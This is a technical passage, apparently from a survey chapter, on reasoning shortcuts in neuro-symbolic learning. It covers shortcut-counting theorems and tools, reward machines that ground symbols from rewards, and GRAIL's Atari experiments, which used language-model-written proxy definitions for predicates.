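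A third theorem, from *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), states that if the count of deterministic shortcuts is zero, every system with a perfect training score has grounded all its concepts as intended. The theorem relies on the assumptions behind the count and on a further condition called *extremality*. Under this condition, if the network splits its probability between two combinations that lead to different answers, the system must be less confident in its answer than if the network had committed to one of them. Without extremality, a system could avoid every deterministic shortcut and still get a perfect training score with vague predicates.

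Systems based on probability theory meet the condition, and every vague shortcut in them is a mixture of clear-cut ones. Systems based on fuzzy logic meet it only with suitable versions of "and" and "or". The earlier ladder calculation doesn't meet it, because its result depends only on the ratio of the two truth values.

### Which meaning training finds

The theorems describe which solutions exist, not which one training will reach, so the counts are not probabilities. Fifteen of the sixteen XOR remappings are shortcuts, but a trained network would have a 94% chance of learning one only if training picked among the sixteen at random.

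*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) provides early evidence that networks learn shortcuts in practice. Its systems predicted labels with high accuracy, but confusion matrices showed that they had learned the wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues list many similar reports from later work and conclude that shortcuts occur naturally in the field's benchmarks, though they say it is difficult to gauge how common shortcuts are in real applications. Some of these benchmarks can't be used to estimate that frequency, because researchers built or selected them to have shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues, for example, assembled tasks in which shortcuts provably exist.

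Training seems to produce some shortcuts more often than others. In one benchmark, the label only indicates whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* finds that networks trained on it tend to merge digits, which it takes as a hint of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions first. A network that reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 gets every label right, and it has to recognise only two kinds of digit instead of ten.

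Simplicity can also favour the intended meaning. When the robot's network receives the whole picture as input, the shortcut in which `right_up` means "the lamp is on" requires the network to compute the XOR internally. Reading each switch's actual position may well be easier. But reading up as down is no harder than reading it as up, so simplicity does not prevent the flip.

The design of the output can push a network towards a confident mistake. Many systems compute the probability of each concept separately and multiply them. Suppose a picture comes with the label "lamp on". With no other evidence, (0, 1) and (1, 0) should each have a probability of 50%. Separate outputs can't express this. If each concept has a probability of 0.5, all four pairs are equally likely and the correct answer gets a probability of only 50%. That probability can reach 100% only if the network becomes certain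 of one of the two pairs. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* shows that this design keeps systems from representing their uncertainty about combinations of concepts. The training score improves as the network becomes more certain of either pair, even if it is the wrong one.

The formula used to compute "and" also determines which predicate training changes after a mistake. Takemura and Inoue compare several formulas. If a rule takes the minimum of its truth values, the whole correction goes to the smallest one. If it multiplies them, the correction to each depends on the others, as with `left_of` and `same_floor`. Training can therefore move two programs with the same rules and the same set of perfect solutions towards different solutions in that set.

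Takemura and Inoue also report that a design with one network output for each logical statement learned far fewer wrong concepts than several established systems did. This may be partly due to the rules rather than the design. Their program for MNIST-Half requires that a pair with the sum 5 consist of a 2 and a 3, in that order, not just that the two digits add up to 5. This excludes the two wrong readings from the start.

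In another task, the training data contain no labels for the digit 6, and a rule is meant to make up for this: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. But a network can satisfy the rule perfectly by never recognising an upside-down image as a 9. The rule then never applies, and the network learns nothing about what a 6 looks like.

### Checking a task before training

Designers can work out the count before training because it depends only on the rules, the training data and the set of possible remappings. Counting by hand soon becomes impossible, since two yes-or-no concepts have 256 remappings, three have about 17 million, and four have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

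Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program, countrss, to count the remappings that fit the training data. It represents each remapping as a table of zeros and ones that shows which learned value each true value becomes. It then builds a logical formula that a table satisfies exactly when every true value has one learned value and every training example gets the right label. The number of remappings that fit the data is therefore the number of solutions to the formula, and counting such solutions is a well-studied problem. For large tasks, countrss uses an approximate counter, which comes within a chosen margin of the true number with a chosen probability.

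The program assumes that the network handles each concept separately, because otherwise the formula would be far too large for current software. A count of zero therefore doesn't cover a network that reads everything at once. The approach also has trouble when the number of concepts is large. One benchmark with abstract patterns in the style of Kandinsky has 18 concepts with three values each, which gives about 387 million combinations.

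Often a designer only needs to know whether any shortcut exists. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which the unknowns are the meanings of the network's outputs and must satisfy the task's rules. The algorithm first checks that the intended meanings satisfy all the rules. Then it forbids that solution and searches for another. If a complete search finds none, this certifies that the task has no shortcuts of the kind the search covers.

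It would be convenient if one could just try swapping each pair of concepts and see whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts must pass this test, but they also give an example that passes and still has two shortcuts. A network has three outputs that should mean 0, 1 and 2. The rules require the second to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, where counting returns to 0 after 2. Three assignments satisfy the rules:

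| First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping any two values in any row breaks a rule. For example, swapping 0 and 1 in the first row gives 1, 0, 2, and 0 doesn't follow 1. But the rules still allow all three values to move forward by the same amount, because they fix the order of the concepts around a circle but not the starting point. Three outputs for morning, afternoon and night would have the same problem if the rules only specified which part of the day follows which.

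In the worst case, certifying a task is hard. Takemura and colleagues prove that it is coNP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast on every task. Their tests on eight benchmarks nevertheless took about half a second or less each:

| Task | Shortcuts if concepts may merge | Shortcuts if they may not |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of only even or only odd digits | 35 | 1 |
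| Systems of equations with digits | 4 | 0 |
| Driving, real images | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| Driving, simulated images | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| Objects in 3D scenes | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky patterns | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |

The only shortcut for XOR is the flip from the hallway example. The search stopped at 10,000, so the true numbers for driving may be much higher. But for the last four tasks, the researchers used two to eight made-up examples instead of the full training data. More examples can only remove shortcuts, so a network trained on the real data might face fewer.

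The two columns also show that a certificate can guarantee less than it seems to. MNIST-Half has no shortcuts if every concept must have its own output, but it has two if the network may read different digits as the same one. Ordinary training does not prevent such merging, and the car's `red_light` is an example of it. A designer who wants to rule out that kind of mistake has to run the search with merging allowed.

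Both programs check tasks that have labels. For a task with rewards, a designer could replace "the label is right" with "the action is one of the best in this situation", as in the count for the hallway robot. That is easy when there are four situations and the task ends after one action. In a long game, the designer would need to know the best actions in every state, and people usually use reinforcement learning because they don't know those actions.

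## Learning symbols from reward when the logic of the task is known

Designers can often describe the task in a long game as a series of events, such as "get the key, then go to the door", even when they can't list the best action in every state. A program given this description can learn a good deal from its rewards about what its symbols mean, because each reward shows how far the task has advanced.

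### Reward machines

Programmers write the reward function but usually hide it from the agent. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) proposed showing it to the agent as a *reward machine*, a small automaton made of a handful of states with arrows between them. At each step, the machine checks which symbols are true, follows the matching arrow and outputs a reward. In the paper's main example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its starting state until `coffee` is true, then moves to another state, where it outputs a reward of 1 as soon as `office` is true. If `decoration` becomes true at any time, the episode ends with no reward.

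For the key and the door, suppose each symbol describes the cell the agent is standing on: `key`, `door` or `empty`. The machine is in state 0 before the agent has the key, in state 1 once it has the key, and in state 2 when it has reached the door with it. Each step costs two points in state 0, one point in state 1 and nothing in state 2. One episode might go like this:

| Step | Symbol | State after the step | Reward |
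|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `empty` | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | `door` | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | `key` | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | `empty` | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | `door` | 2 | 0 |

The agent is at the door in steps 2 and 5. If the screen doesn't show what the agent is carrying, the two images are identical, yet the rewards differ. An agent that sees only the current image can't learn this task properly. Adding the machine's state to the image solves the problem, because the state records whether the agent has the key.

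The symbols come from a *labelling function*, which maps each situation to the symbols that are true in it. This function is the grounding. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, point out that users have to write one by hand for each environment and task. They replace it with formulas that the machine applies directly to the agent's observations. This is convenient when an observation consists of a few meaningful numbers, such as coordinates. Writing a formula for "standing on a key" would be much harder if the observation were a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which consists of 12,288 numbers.

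### The same task with only images and rewards

Without the labelling function, the program is still given the machine, but otherwise it receives only five unlabelled images and the rewards −2, −2, −1, −1 and 0.

The reward changes from −2 to −1 at step 3, and only `key` moves the machine from state 0 to state 1, so the third image must show the key. By the same reasoning, the fifth image must show the door. The second image is identical to the fifth, so it shows the door too. The first image can't show the key and the fourth can't show the door, because the machine would have advanced in either case. If these two images look alike, they must both be `empty`.

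The program can deduce less if the reward is a single point at the end. The fifth image must still show the door, and so must the second, which is identical. The first can't show the key, because then the point would have arrived at step 2. But the key could be in the third image, or in the fourth if the fourth looks different from the first. The program can deduce even less from an episode that fails.

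In the ladder game, training raised a truth value if doing so made high-reward actions more likely. Here, the program instead looks for symbols that explain the rewards it received, so a low reward can be as informative as a high one.

### A soft automaton that can be trained

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) uses gradient descent to do this kind of deduction. A neural network called the *grounder* maps each image to a probability distribution over the symbols. The grounder is the concept extractor, and the reward machine is the inference layer.

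An ordinary automaton needs one definite symbol at each step. Theirs accepts probabilities and keeps a probability for each of its states:

$$q_t = \sum_i p_t[i]\, q_{t-1} M_i \qquad\qquad \hat{r}_t = q_t R$$

Here $p_t[i]$ is the probability that the grounder gives symbol $i$ for image $t$, and $q_t$ is the list of state probabilities after that image. The matrix $M_i$ has a 1 in row $j$ and column $k$ if symbol $i$ moves the machine from state $j$ to state $k$. The matrix $R$ links each state to its reward, so $\hat{r}_t$ gives a probability for every possible reward. The designers fill in $M$ and $R$ from the known task, and training changes only the weights of the grounder.

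Suppose the first image of an episode shows the key, but the untrained grounder gives `key` 0.2, `door` 0.3 and `empty` 0.5. Only `key` leads out of state 0, so the machine is in state 0 with probability 0.8 and in state 1 with probability 0.2. It therefore predicts a reward of −2 with 80% probability and −1 with 20%. The actual reward is −1. Training compares the two with the *cross-entropy*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the actual reward:

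$$L = -\sum_t \log \hat{r}_t[\text{reward received at step } t]$$

This step adds $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ to the loss. The derivative with respect to the probability of `key` is $-1/0.2 = -5$, so the loss falls as that probability rises. Gradient descent therefore raises it, even though the grounder has received no label for the key in the image.

The second image shows the door, and the grounder assigns 0.1 to `key`, 0.5 to `door` and 0.4 to `empty`. The state probabilities become 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. The actual reward is 0, to which the system had assigned a probability of only 0.10. This probability is the product of 0.2, for `key` in the first image, and 0.5, for `door` in the second. Training can raise it by increasing either factor, so the second reward also corrects the prediction for the first image.

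The agent learns the symbols while it learns to act. As the agent plays, the program stores the images and rewards and retrains the grounder on them every 120 episodes. The policy receives the current image and an estimate of the machine's state. This estimate is unreliable at first and improves as the grounder does.

Umili and colleagues found that the grounder learned too little from a reward given only at the end, so they made the reward depend on the distance to the nearest final state of the machine, as in the key-and-door example. Several states can still have the same reward, so the reward doesn't always identify the state.

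### Good returns and uncertain names

The experiments used a grid inspired by Minecraft, with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. The agent received its coordinates in one version and a 64-by-64-pixel image in the other. The eight tasks combined instructions to visit certain items in any order, to visit them in a given order, and to never touch certain items.

Umili and colleagues compared three agents that used the same learning algorithm. The first had a recurrent neural network, which keeps a learned memory of past inputs, but was given no information about the task's logic. The second had an ordinary reward machine with the true symbols, and its performance served as the expected upper limit for the others. The third had a Neural Reward Machine and was given the logic but not the symbols. Over 10,000 episodes, the third agent's learning curve came close to the second's, especially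 when it received coordinates instead of images. The first agent usually did much worse, often settling early on a poor strategy.

They reported returns for these experiments, but not how often the grounder named an item correctly. Umili, Argenziano and colleagues (2023) measured both for an earlier version of the system in *Visual Reward Machines*. Their agent had to collect the pickaxe and the gem in either order and then go to the door, without touching lava. They first trained the grounder on part of a prepared set of 40 episodes, half of them successful. It could predict the rewards almost perfectly while its accuracy on single images stayed below 100%, because it could swap the labels for the gem and the pickaxe without making its reward predictions worse. A conventional network without the task's logic reached only 40% accuracy on the sequences.

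When the agent collected its own data, the system predicted rewards well from the beginning, but its accuracy on symbols didn't peak until about 800 of the 1,000 episodes had passed. The symbol `door` was particularly difficult because the system could learn its meaning only from completed tasks, and the agent had to become fairly good before it completed any.

### Which tasks settle the meanings of their symbols

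Umili and colleagues call a symbol *ungroundable* if another symbol can replace it without changing the logic of the task. They count these replacements, or remappings, in the same way as the shortcuts for the light switches, but over sequences of symbols instead of single inputs. A remapping can send each symbol to any symbol, so five symbols have $5^5 = 3{,}125$ remappings. They count only those that leave the rewards unchanged for every possible sequence, and call them *unremovable* because no amount of data can rule them out.

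Their algorithm starts with all 3,125 remappings and tries them on sequences of one symbol. It discards every remapping that changes a reward, extends the sequences by one symbol, and repeats. It stops extending a sequence when further symbols can't reveal anything new, for example because the task is over under both readings. The algorithm took about a second or less for each task, while checking every remapping in full took about four to eleven minutes.

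The counts below include the intended meanings. The letters stand for items, and the last column gives the remappings that account for each number:

| Task | Remappings that keep all rewards | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b in any order | 54 | a and b can swap (2), and the three unused symbols are interchangeable (27) |
| Visit a, b and c in any order | 24 | a, b and c can trade places (6), and so can the two unused symbols (4) |
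| Visit a, then b | 27 | Only the three unused symbols |
| Visit a, then b, and c at any time | 4 | Only the two unused symbols |
| Visit a and b in any order, never c | 8 | a and b can swap (2), and the two unused symbols are interchangeable (4) |
| Visit a and b in any order, never c or d | 8 | a and b can swap (2), and c and d are interchangeable (4) |
| Visit a, then b, never c | 4 | Only the two unused symbols |
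| Visit a, then b, never c or d | 4 | c and d are interchangeable |

"Interchangeable" here includes merging, so a grounder may call both c and d by the same name.

The task "visit a, then b, and c at any time" determines the meaning of every symbol it mentions. If the grounder swapped a and b, it would predict progress when the agent reached b first, and the observed reward would not match. The task "visit a and b in any order" does not rule out this swap. Suppose the grounder labels the pickaxe as a gem and the gem as a pickaxe. After the agent picks up the pickaxe, the machine records that the agent has the gem and still needs the pickaxe. When the agent then reaches the real gem, the machine correctly gives the next reward. The agent loses no reward, but anyone who reads the machine's state after the first pickup will be wrong about which item the agent has.

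Here too, testing one pair of symbols at a time can miss a swap. Umili's doctoral thesis, *Discovering Logical Knowledge in Non-Symbolic Domains*, gives the example of a gate built from four bricks, in which brick 0 has to rest on brick 2 and brick 1 on brick 3. Exchanging only 0 and 1 changes the instructions, and so does exchanging only 2 and 3, but exchanging both pairs leaves them unchanged. A grounder that learns from these instructions should therefore get either all the bricks right or all of them wrong.

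Umili saw such all-or-nothing results in experiments with handwritten zeros and ones. The training data showed only whether a whole sequence of digits satisfied a given rule. With some rules, accuracy on sequences approached 100% while accuracy on single digits approached 0%, because the network had swapped the two labels. To combine the results, Umili plotted $50 + |x - 50|$ instead of the accuracy $x$. This is a fair measure of whether the network separates the two digits, but a network that calls every zero a one and every one a zero scores 100%.

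The counts assume that the agent can encounter every sequence of symbols. In a real grid, the agent has to cross empty cells between items and may never try some orders, so the rewards may rule out fewer wrong meanings. The counts also assume that the grounder treats all images of an item alike. If the pickaxe is always in the same cell, "standing on the pickaxe" and "standing in that cell" are true at the same times, so no reward in that grid can distinguish them.

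### One grounder for ten thousand instructions

In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) removed this coincidence by placing the items at random in every episode. They noted that with a fixed layout, the grounder would only have to recognise one image for each symbol. Their grid has 49 cells, and each of five items (pickaxe, lava, door, apple and egg) occupies two of them. Their other environment, FlatWorld, is a continuous plane with coloured circles, and each symbol means being inside a circle of a particular colour.

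They also trained one agent to follow many instructions, each written as a formula in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until". One formula, in effect, requires the agent to avoid lava until it reaches the egg, then until it reaches the pickaxe, then until it reaches the door. The training set contained 10,000 formulas, each with its own automaton, and all shared a single grounder.

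At each step, the grounder outputs the most likely symbol, and the program deletes the part of the formula that this symbol satisfies. Another network encodes the rest of the formula, and the policy uses this encoding and the image to choose an action. To train the grounder, the program runs each stored episode through the automaton for its formula and compares the predicted rewards with those received, as before.

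The reward is 1 when the agent fulfils the formula, −1 when it makes this impossible, and 0 otherwise. Rewards this sparse were too weak for a single task, but using many different formulas compensates for this. Some formulas name only one item, so an agent that earns a reward of 1 for "go to the egg" must be standing on an egg. The program also keeps episodes in which the grounder's output indicated success or failure but no reward or penalty arrived, because the grounder must have made an error in them.

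Pannacci and colleagues compared their agent with one that received the true symbols and with an older method by Kuo and colleagues, which also has to manage without them. That method assembles a network for each formula from small modules, one for each symbol and operator. The table gives the average return, where 1 means that the agent always succeeded:

| Environment and instructions | Learned symbols | Kuo and colleagues | True symbols |
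|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, sequences of up to 5 items | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| Grid, sequences of 15 items | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Grid, sequences with an item to avoid | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| Grid, longer sequences with an item to avoid | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
| FlatWorld, one sequence | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| FlatWorld, two sequences at once | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
| FlatWorld, a sequence with a colour to avoid | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |

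The agents had never trained on instructions as long as those in the second and fourth rows, or on two sequences at once in FlatWorld.

Unlike the 2024 experiments, these also measured whether the grounder named the symbols correctly. In the grid, its accuracy levelled off within a million frames, about 5% of the training run. This happened sooner when the instructions included something to avoid, because failures then produced a reward of −1. In FlatWorld, accuracy passed 95% but did not reach 100% because it is hard to see exactly when the agent has entered a circle, which is a small case of a shifted boundary.

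In the last row of the table, no agent learned the task, not even the one given the true symbols, yet the grounder again exceeded 95% accuracy. A grounder that learns by explaining rewards can apparently learn from an agent's failures. But when every agent fails, the returns can't be used as an independent check on the grounder's symbols. High overall accuracy can also hide errors on rare symbols, as with the car's `pedestrian` predicate.

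### What people still supply

These results are the best evidence so far that reward can give symbols their intended meanings. They require a person to write down the logic of the task, and each symbol must have a role in that logic that no other symbol shares. The name `door` has an effect here that `left_of` didn't have in the ladder game, because the written logic specifies when doors matter. People also supply meaning through the reward. The simulator can reward the agent for reaching the door with the key only because its code already contains the correct labelling function. A person who watched the agent and gave the rewards could replace that code, but would have to recognise keys and doors.

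When the program must also learn the logic, it loses much of this support. Umili tried to train the grounder and the machine together on the Minecraft task and on sequences of handwritten digits, but both attempts failed. The system could oversimplify the symbols and then learn an oversimplified machine to match, which fitted the training data but generalized poorly.

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, later had more success, measured by returns. Their system learned both the symbols and the machine from rewards alone and generally did better than recurrent networks, especially on tasks with something to avoid. They gave it the correct number of symbols, five, and reported only returns, which don't show whether any symbol identified the pickaxe. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also addresses this harder problem, starting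 with neither the machine nor the labelling function.

Even a perfect solution to that problem would not determine which name belongs to which symbol, for the same reason that the ladder program could swap left and right without losing reward once it learned its own rules. There are 120 ways to rearrange five symbols, so each solution has 120 versions that earn identical rewards. Somebody has to compare the symbols with the images to find out which one, if any, should be called `pickaxe`.

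## An Atari experiment with and without definitions for the predicates

The systems in the key-and-door tasks learned their symbols with the help of a written task description. GRAIL, the agent that plays Kangaroo, has no such description. It is much more like the ladder program, with rules for choosing actions and a small network behind each predicate. Shindo and colleagues write that training such networks only for reward "frequently leads to poor or uninterpretable alignments" between predicates and concepts. They cite no study for this, but they trained some agents this way and compared them with agents that also received a rough definition of each predicate.

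### "Left of" in three games

The experiments cover three Atari games, and "left of" needs a different extension in each. In Kangaroo, `left_of_ladder` should be true only if the character is to the left of a ladder and on the same platform, because the character can't walk to a ladder on another platform. In Seaquest, the submarine moves freely, so `left_of_diver` should be true whenever it is to the left of a diver, at any depth. In Skiing, the skier heads downhill through gates marked by flags, and the predicate should depend on which side of the next gate's midpoint the skier is on. It should become true before the skier draws level with the flags, because steering takes time.

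An expert can write separate code for each game, but this takes trial and error. *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Rößler, 2025), the master's thesis behind GRAIL, gives the example of `on_ladder`. The character obviously has to overlap with a ladder to climb it, but the exact region that counts is hidden in the game's code.

GRAIL learns the region instead. Each valuation function has the form

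$$v\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{W},\ \frac{y_1 - y_2}{H}\right)$$

where $(x_1, y_1)$ is the position of the character, $(x_2, y_2)$ is the position of the other object, and $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the screen. Kangaroo's screen is 160 points wide, so if the character is 40 points to the left of a ladder, the first input is −0.25. The two inputs go through a layer of 64 units and a layer of 32 to a single output between 0 and 1. That makes 2,305 adjustable numbers, and the same network judges every ladder on the screen.

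Because each network has only two inputs, one picture can show everything it has learned. The researchers pick a ladder, move the character to every position on the screen, and colour each position by the predicate's truth value there. This limits how opaque a predicate can get, because anyone can see the region it covers, even if that region is strange.

### Rough definitions from a language model

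For each predicate, the researchers asked a language model, either GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet, to write a *proxy function*, a short piece of code that serves as a rough definition. The prompt included the sizes of the screen and the objects, a few rules of the game, and the predicate's purpose. For `left_of_ladder`, they asked for code that decides whether the character is left of a ladder and can reach it by going right. The prompt therefore gave the model more information than the ordinary meaning of "left of".

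In the example Shindo and colleagues give, the function returns 1 if the character is to the left of the ladder and their vertical positions differ by at most 8 points, and 0 otherwise. The second condition is the model's approximation of "on the same platform". It leaves little margin, because judging by the sizes in the prompt, the centres of a ladder and of a character standing at its foot are already 5.5 points apart.

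GRAIL doesn't use the proxy to choose actions. During training, it compares the proxy with the learned network on a grid of 49 by 49 possible offsets and penalises disagreement:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{2401}\sum_{i=1}^{2401}\bigl[-\hat{v}_i \log v_i - (1-\hat{v}_i)\log(1-v_i)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat{v}_i$ is the proxy's output at grid point $i$ and $v_i$ is the network's. If the network outputs 0.8 where the proxy outputs 1, the point contributes 0.22 to the sum. If the proxy outputs 0 there, the point contributes 1.61. GRAIL averages this loss over all the predicates it aligns and adds it to the usual reinforcement learning loss:

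$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + c\left(1 - \delta\,\frac{t}{T}\right)L_{\text{align}}$$

The *alignment weight* $c$ sets how strongly the proxy influences training, $t$ is the current training step and $T$ is the last one. This influence stays constant if $\delta$ is 0 and fades to zero if $\delta$ is 1. With $c = 0.3$ and $\delta = 1$, the effective weight is 0.15 halfway through training and 0 at the end. Setting $c$ to 0 gives reward-only training.

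The grid is coarse for a definition as narrow as the printed one. Kangaroo's screen is 210 pixels high, so neighbouring grid rows are 8.4 pixels apart. A band of 8 pixels on either side of the ladder's centre contains only one row, and the printed proxy is 1 at only 24 of the 2,401 grid points. A network that output 0.01 everywhere would have a loss of about 0.06, compared with 0.69 for one that output 0.5 everywhere. So this proxy would mostly teach the network where the predicate is false. Rößler suggests comparing the two functions on situations the agent meets, which would avoid making most of the comparison at offsets that rarely or never occur.

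### Returns with the enemies removed

GRAIL learns these predicates in the first of its two training stages, which has fixed rules, no enemies and no neural policy. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the child in Kangaroo or for rescuing six divers in Seaquest. This stage lasts 10 million steps, and each episode lasts at most 3,000 steps. In Kangaroo, each episode starts on either the middle or the upper floor.

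Shindo and colleagues report these average returns, with standard deviations, from three training runs per agent. In Skiing the scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better:

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network without rules | 1045 ± 577 | 453 ± 93 | −5492 ± 2496 |
| Learned predicates, reward only | 1280 ± 372 | 953 ± 14 | −5086 ± 128 |
| Fixed proxies from GPT-4o | 1112 ± 40 | 783 ± 63 | −5171 ± 124 |
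| Fixed proxies from Claude | 910 ± 63 | 559 ± 46 | −5388 ± 60 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o's proxies | 3540 ± 131 | 874 ± 40 | −5253 ± 95 |
| GRAIL with Claude's proxies | 3625 ± 36 | 981 ± 162 | −5021 ± 22 |
| Expert definitions | 3683 ± 29 | 983 ± 93 | not reported |

In Kangaroo, agents trained only on reward scored about a third as much as agents given expert definitions. GRAIL, which combined reward with rough definitions, scored nearly as much as the agents with expert definitions. Both GRAIL agents reached the child twice per episode. The other agents' results imply about 1,800 points per climb, and at that rate the reward-only agents managed about 0.7 climbs per episode. Agents that used the rough definitions unchanged did even worse than those trained only on reward.

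In Seaquest, by contrast, the reward-only agents came within about 3% of the experts and did better than one of the two GRAIL agents. They also placed second in Skiing, again ahead of GRAIL with GPT-4o's proxies. Adding the proxies to reward made a large difference in one of the three games.

The comparison also slightly favours GRAIL, because the researchers tried four alignment weights between 0.03 and 1.0 and reported the best result for each game, while reward-only training has one setting. This advantage can't explain a gap as wide as Kangaroo's, but it could explain the small leads in the other two games.

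Some of the reference scores are also uncertain. For Seaquest, Rößler's thesis has 103 for Claude's fixed proxies and 863 for the expert definitions, while the later paper has 559 and 983. The scores for GRAIL itself are the same in both, so GRAIL with Claude's proxies beat the expert definitions by the thesis's figures but tied with them by the paper's.

### What the reward-only predicates had learned

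An agent's return doesn't show what its predicates mean. The GRAIL paper has no heatmaps of the predicates trained only on reward, but Rößler shows such heatmaps for three training runs in Kangaroo and three in Seaquest.

In Kangaroo, none of the three agents learned the intended meanings. All three learned to climb the top ladder, but `on_ladder` was true of the wrong ladder. Rößler describes the learned concepts as "on the ladder two floors above" and "on the ladder one floor above on the opposing side", so when the character stood on the top ladder, the predicate was true of a ladder one or two floors below. The agents still reached the child if they started on the upper floor, and one also did so from the middle floor.

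Each of these wrong meanings fits in a short phrase, and someone who knew the phrase could predict when the predicate would fire. In Seaquest, Rößler found that the predicates were mostly well grounded without any proxies.

Rößler traces the problem in Kangaroo to the number of ladders. Under the climbing rule, the character should go up if it is on any of the three ladders, and the program combines their truth values with a smooth maximum. If going up turns out well, training has to raise the truth value for at least one ladder, but the reward doesn't indicate which. If the untrained network gives the three ladders 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49, then with GRAIL's smoothing (0.01), about 84% of the correction goes to the first ladder, wherever the character is standing. The correction then increases that ladder's lead, so a small chance difference at the start can determine which ladder the predicate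 attaches to.

Other experience can clear this up. Rößler gives an example with three situations, each described by the character's offset from every ladder:

| Where the character is | Offset from ladder 1 | Offset from ladder 2 | Offset from ladder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On ladder 3 | (0, 100) | (100, 50) | (0, 0) |
| Not on a ladder | (−100, 150) | (0, 100) | (−100, 50) |
| Not on a ladder | (100, 50) | (200, 0) | (100, −50) |

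Going up works only in the first situation, so any of the three offsets in the first row could mean being on a ladder. But (0, 100) also occurs in the second row and (100, 50) in the third, and going up fails in both. That leaves (0, 0), which is correct.

Kangaroo offers few chances to make this comparison, because the ladders never move and the character can be in only a few places. In Seaquest, the submarine can go anywhere and the divers come and go. Sometimes only one diver is on the screen, so there is nothing to confuse it with. Pannacci and colleagues scattered the items in their grid at random for a similar reason.

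This explanation is plausible, but Rößler presents it as a hypothesis and didn't test it separately. Seaquest is also easier in other ways. Success is far more frequent there. Even the neural network without rules made about ten full rescues per episode, compared with 0.6 climbs in Kangaroo. `left_of_diver` also needs only a single vertical boundary, while `left_of_ladder` needs a band as high as one platform. Training reward-only agents in a version of Kangaroo with movable ladders would help separate these explanations.

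The thesis and the paper also print different rules. In the thesis, the agent should go right if `left_of_ladder` is true. The paper adds a second condition, `same_level_ladder`. The confusion that Rößler describes fits the thesis's rules much better. If `same_level_ladder` had worked properly during training, a ladder on another platform would have had almost no effect on the agent's actions.

The Kangaroo result also differs from the reasoning shortcuts in the car and the hallway, where faulty predicates led to correct decisions every time. Because of the faulty predicates in Kangaroo, the agents missed about two thirds of the available reward. Better-grounded predicates would have earned more, but training got stuck before it reached them. The result is evidence that learning from reward can fail, but not that an agent can score perfectly while `on_ladder` has the wrong meaning, because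 no reward-only agent came near a perfect score.

### Too little guidance and too much

Adding a proxy doesn't guarantee a good predicate either. Shindo and colleagues show several that went wrong in Kangaroo even though the agents earned reasonable returns. Two versions of `left_of_ladder` and one of `right_of_ladder` fire for a ladder on a different platform. Two versions of `on_ladder` are biased towards the top platform even when the ladder is lower down. The researchers write that such errors typically arise when the alignment weight is too low.

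The only reward in the first stage is the large one at the top, which they suspect causes that bias. Rößler explains more specifically that training first reinforces the actions just before the reward, which are walking right along the upper floor and climbing the last ladder. The predicates therefore form around the top of the screen, and training has to fit the lower floors to them later.

Rößler also compared alignment weights, using Claude's proxies. With a constant weight of 0.1 or less, `on_ladder` or `left_of_ladder` came to refer to the wrong ladders. At 1.0, the network copied the proxies along with their mistakes. A weight of 0.3 was the best compromise. When the weight faded during training, the network did not copy the proxies even with a starting weight of 1.0, and the learned regions had sharper edges. The proxies seem most useful early in training, when they can steer the network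 towards the right ladder before it settles on a wrong one by chance.

All of this evidence comes from looking at pictures. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports concept accuracy, an F1 score or any other measure of how often a predicate is right. The misaligned examples are a selection, and the well-aligned heatmaps in the paper come from the best training run, though Shindo and colleagues say the other runs look similar.

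The researchers could fairly easily have counted how often each learned predicate in Kangaroo agreed with the experts' code on the screens the agent visited, because that code already exists and agents that use it succeed at the task. For Skiing, they report no expert definitions and show no reward-only heatmaps, so it is unknown whether the predicates trained only on reward match their names, despite the good scores.

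The nine reward-only runs weakly support the word "frequently". Three ended with clearly wrong predicates, three with mostly correct ones, and three with predicates that nobody has described.

### Moving away from the proxy

In Kangaroo, the alignment loss was a poor measure of how far a predicate had strayed from its meaning. The loss rose as the agents got better at reaching the child, so the predicates improved by moving away from their definitions.

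The proxies' flaws explain why. Claude's version of `left_of_ladder` covered nearly the full height of each floor but output 0 when the character was too far from the ladder horizontally. GPT-4o's version reached across the whole floor, but the band it covered was too low. A character at the far left of a platform whose ladder is at the far right is left of the ladder by any ordinary standard, but Claude's proxy outputs 0. A network that correctly outputs 0.9 there adds 2.30 to the sum in the alignment loss, while one that follows the proxy and outputs 0.1 adds only 0.11.

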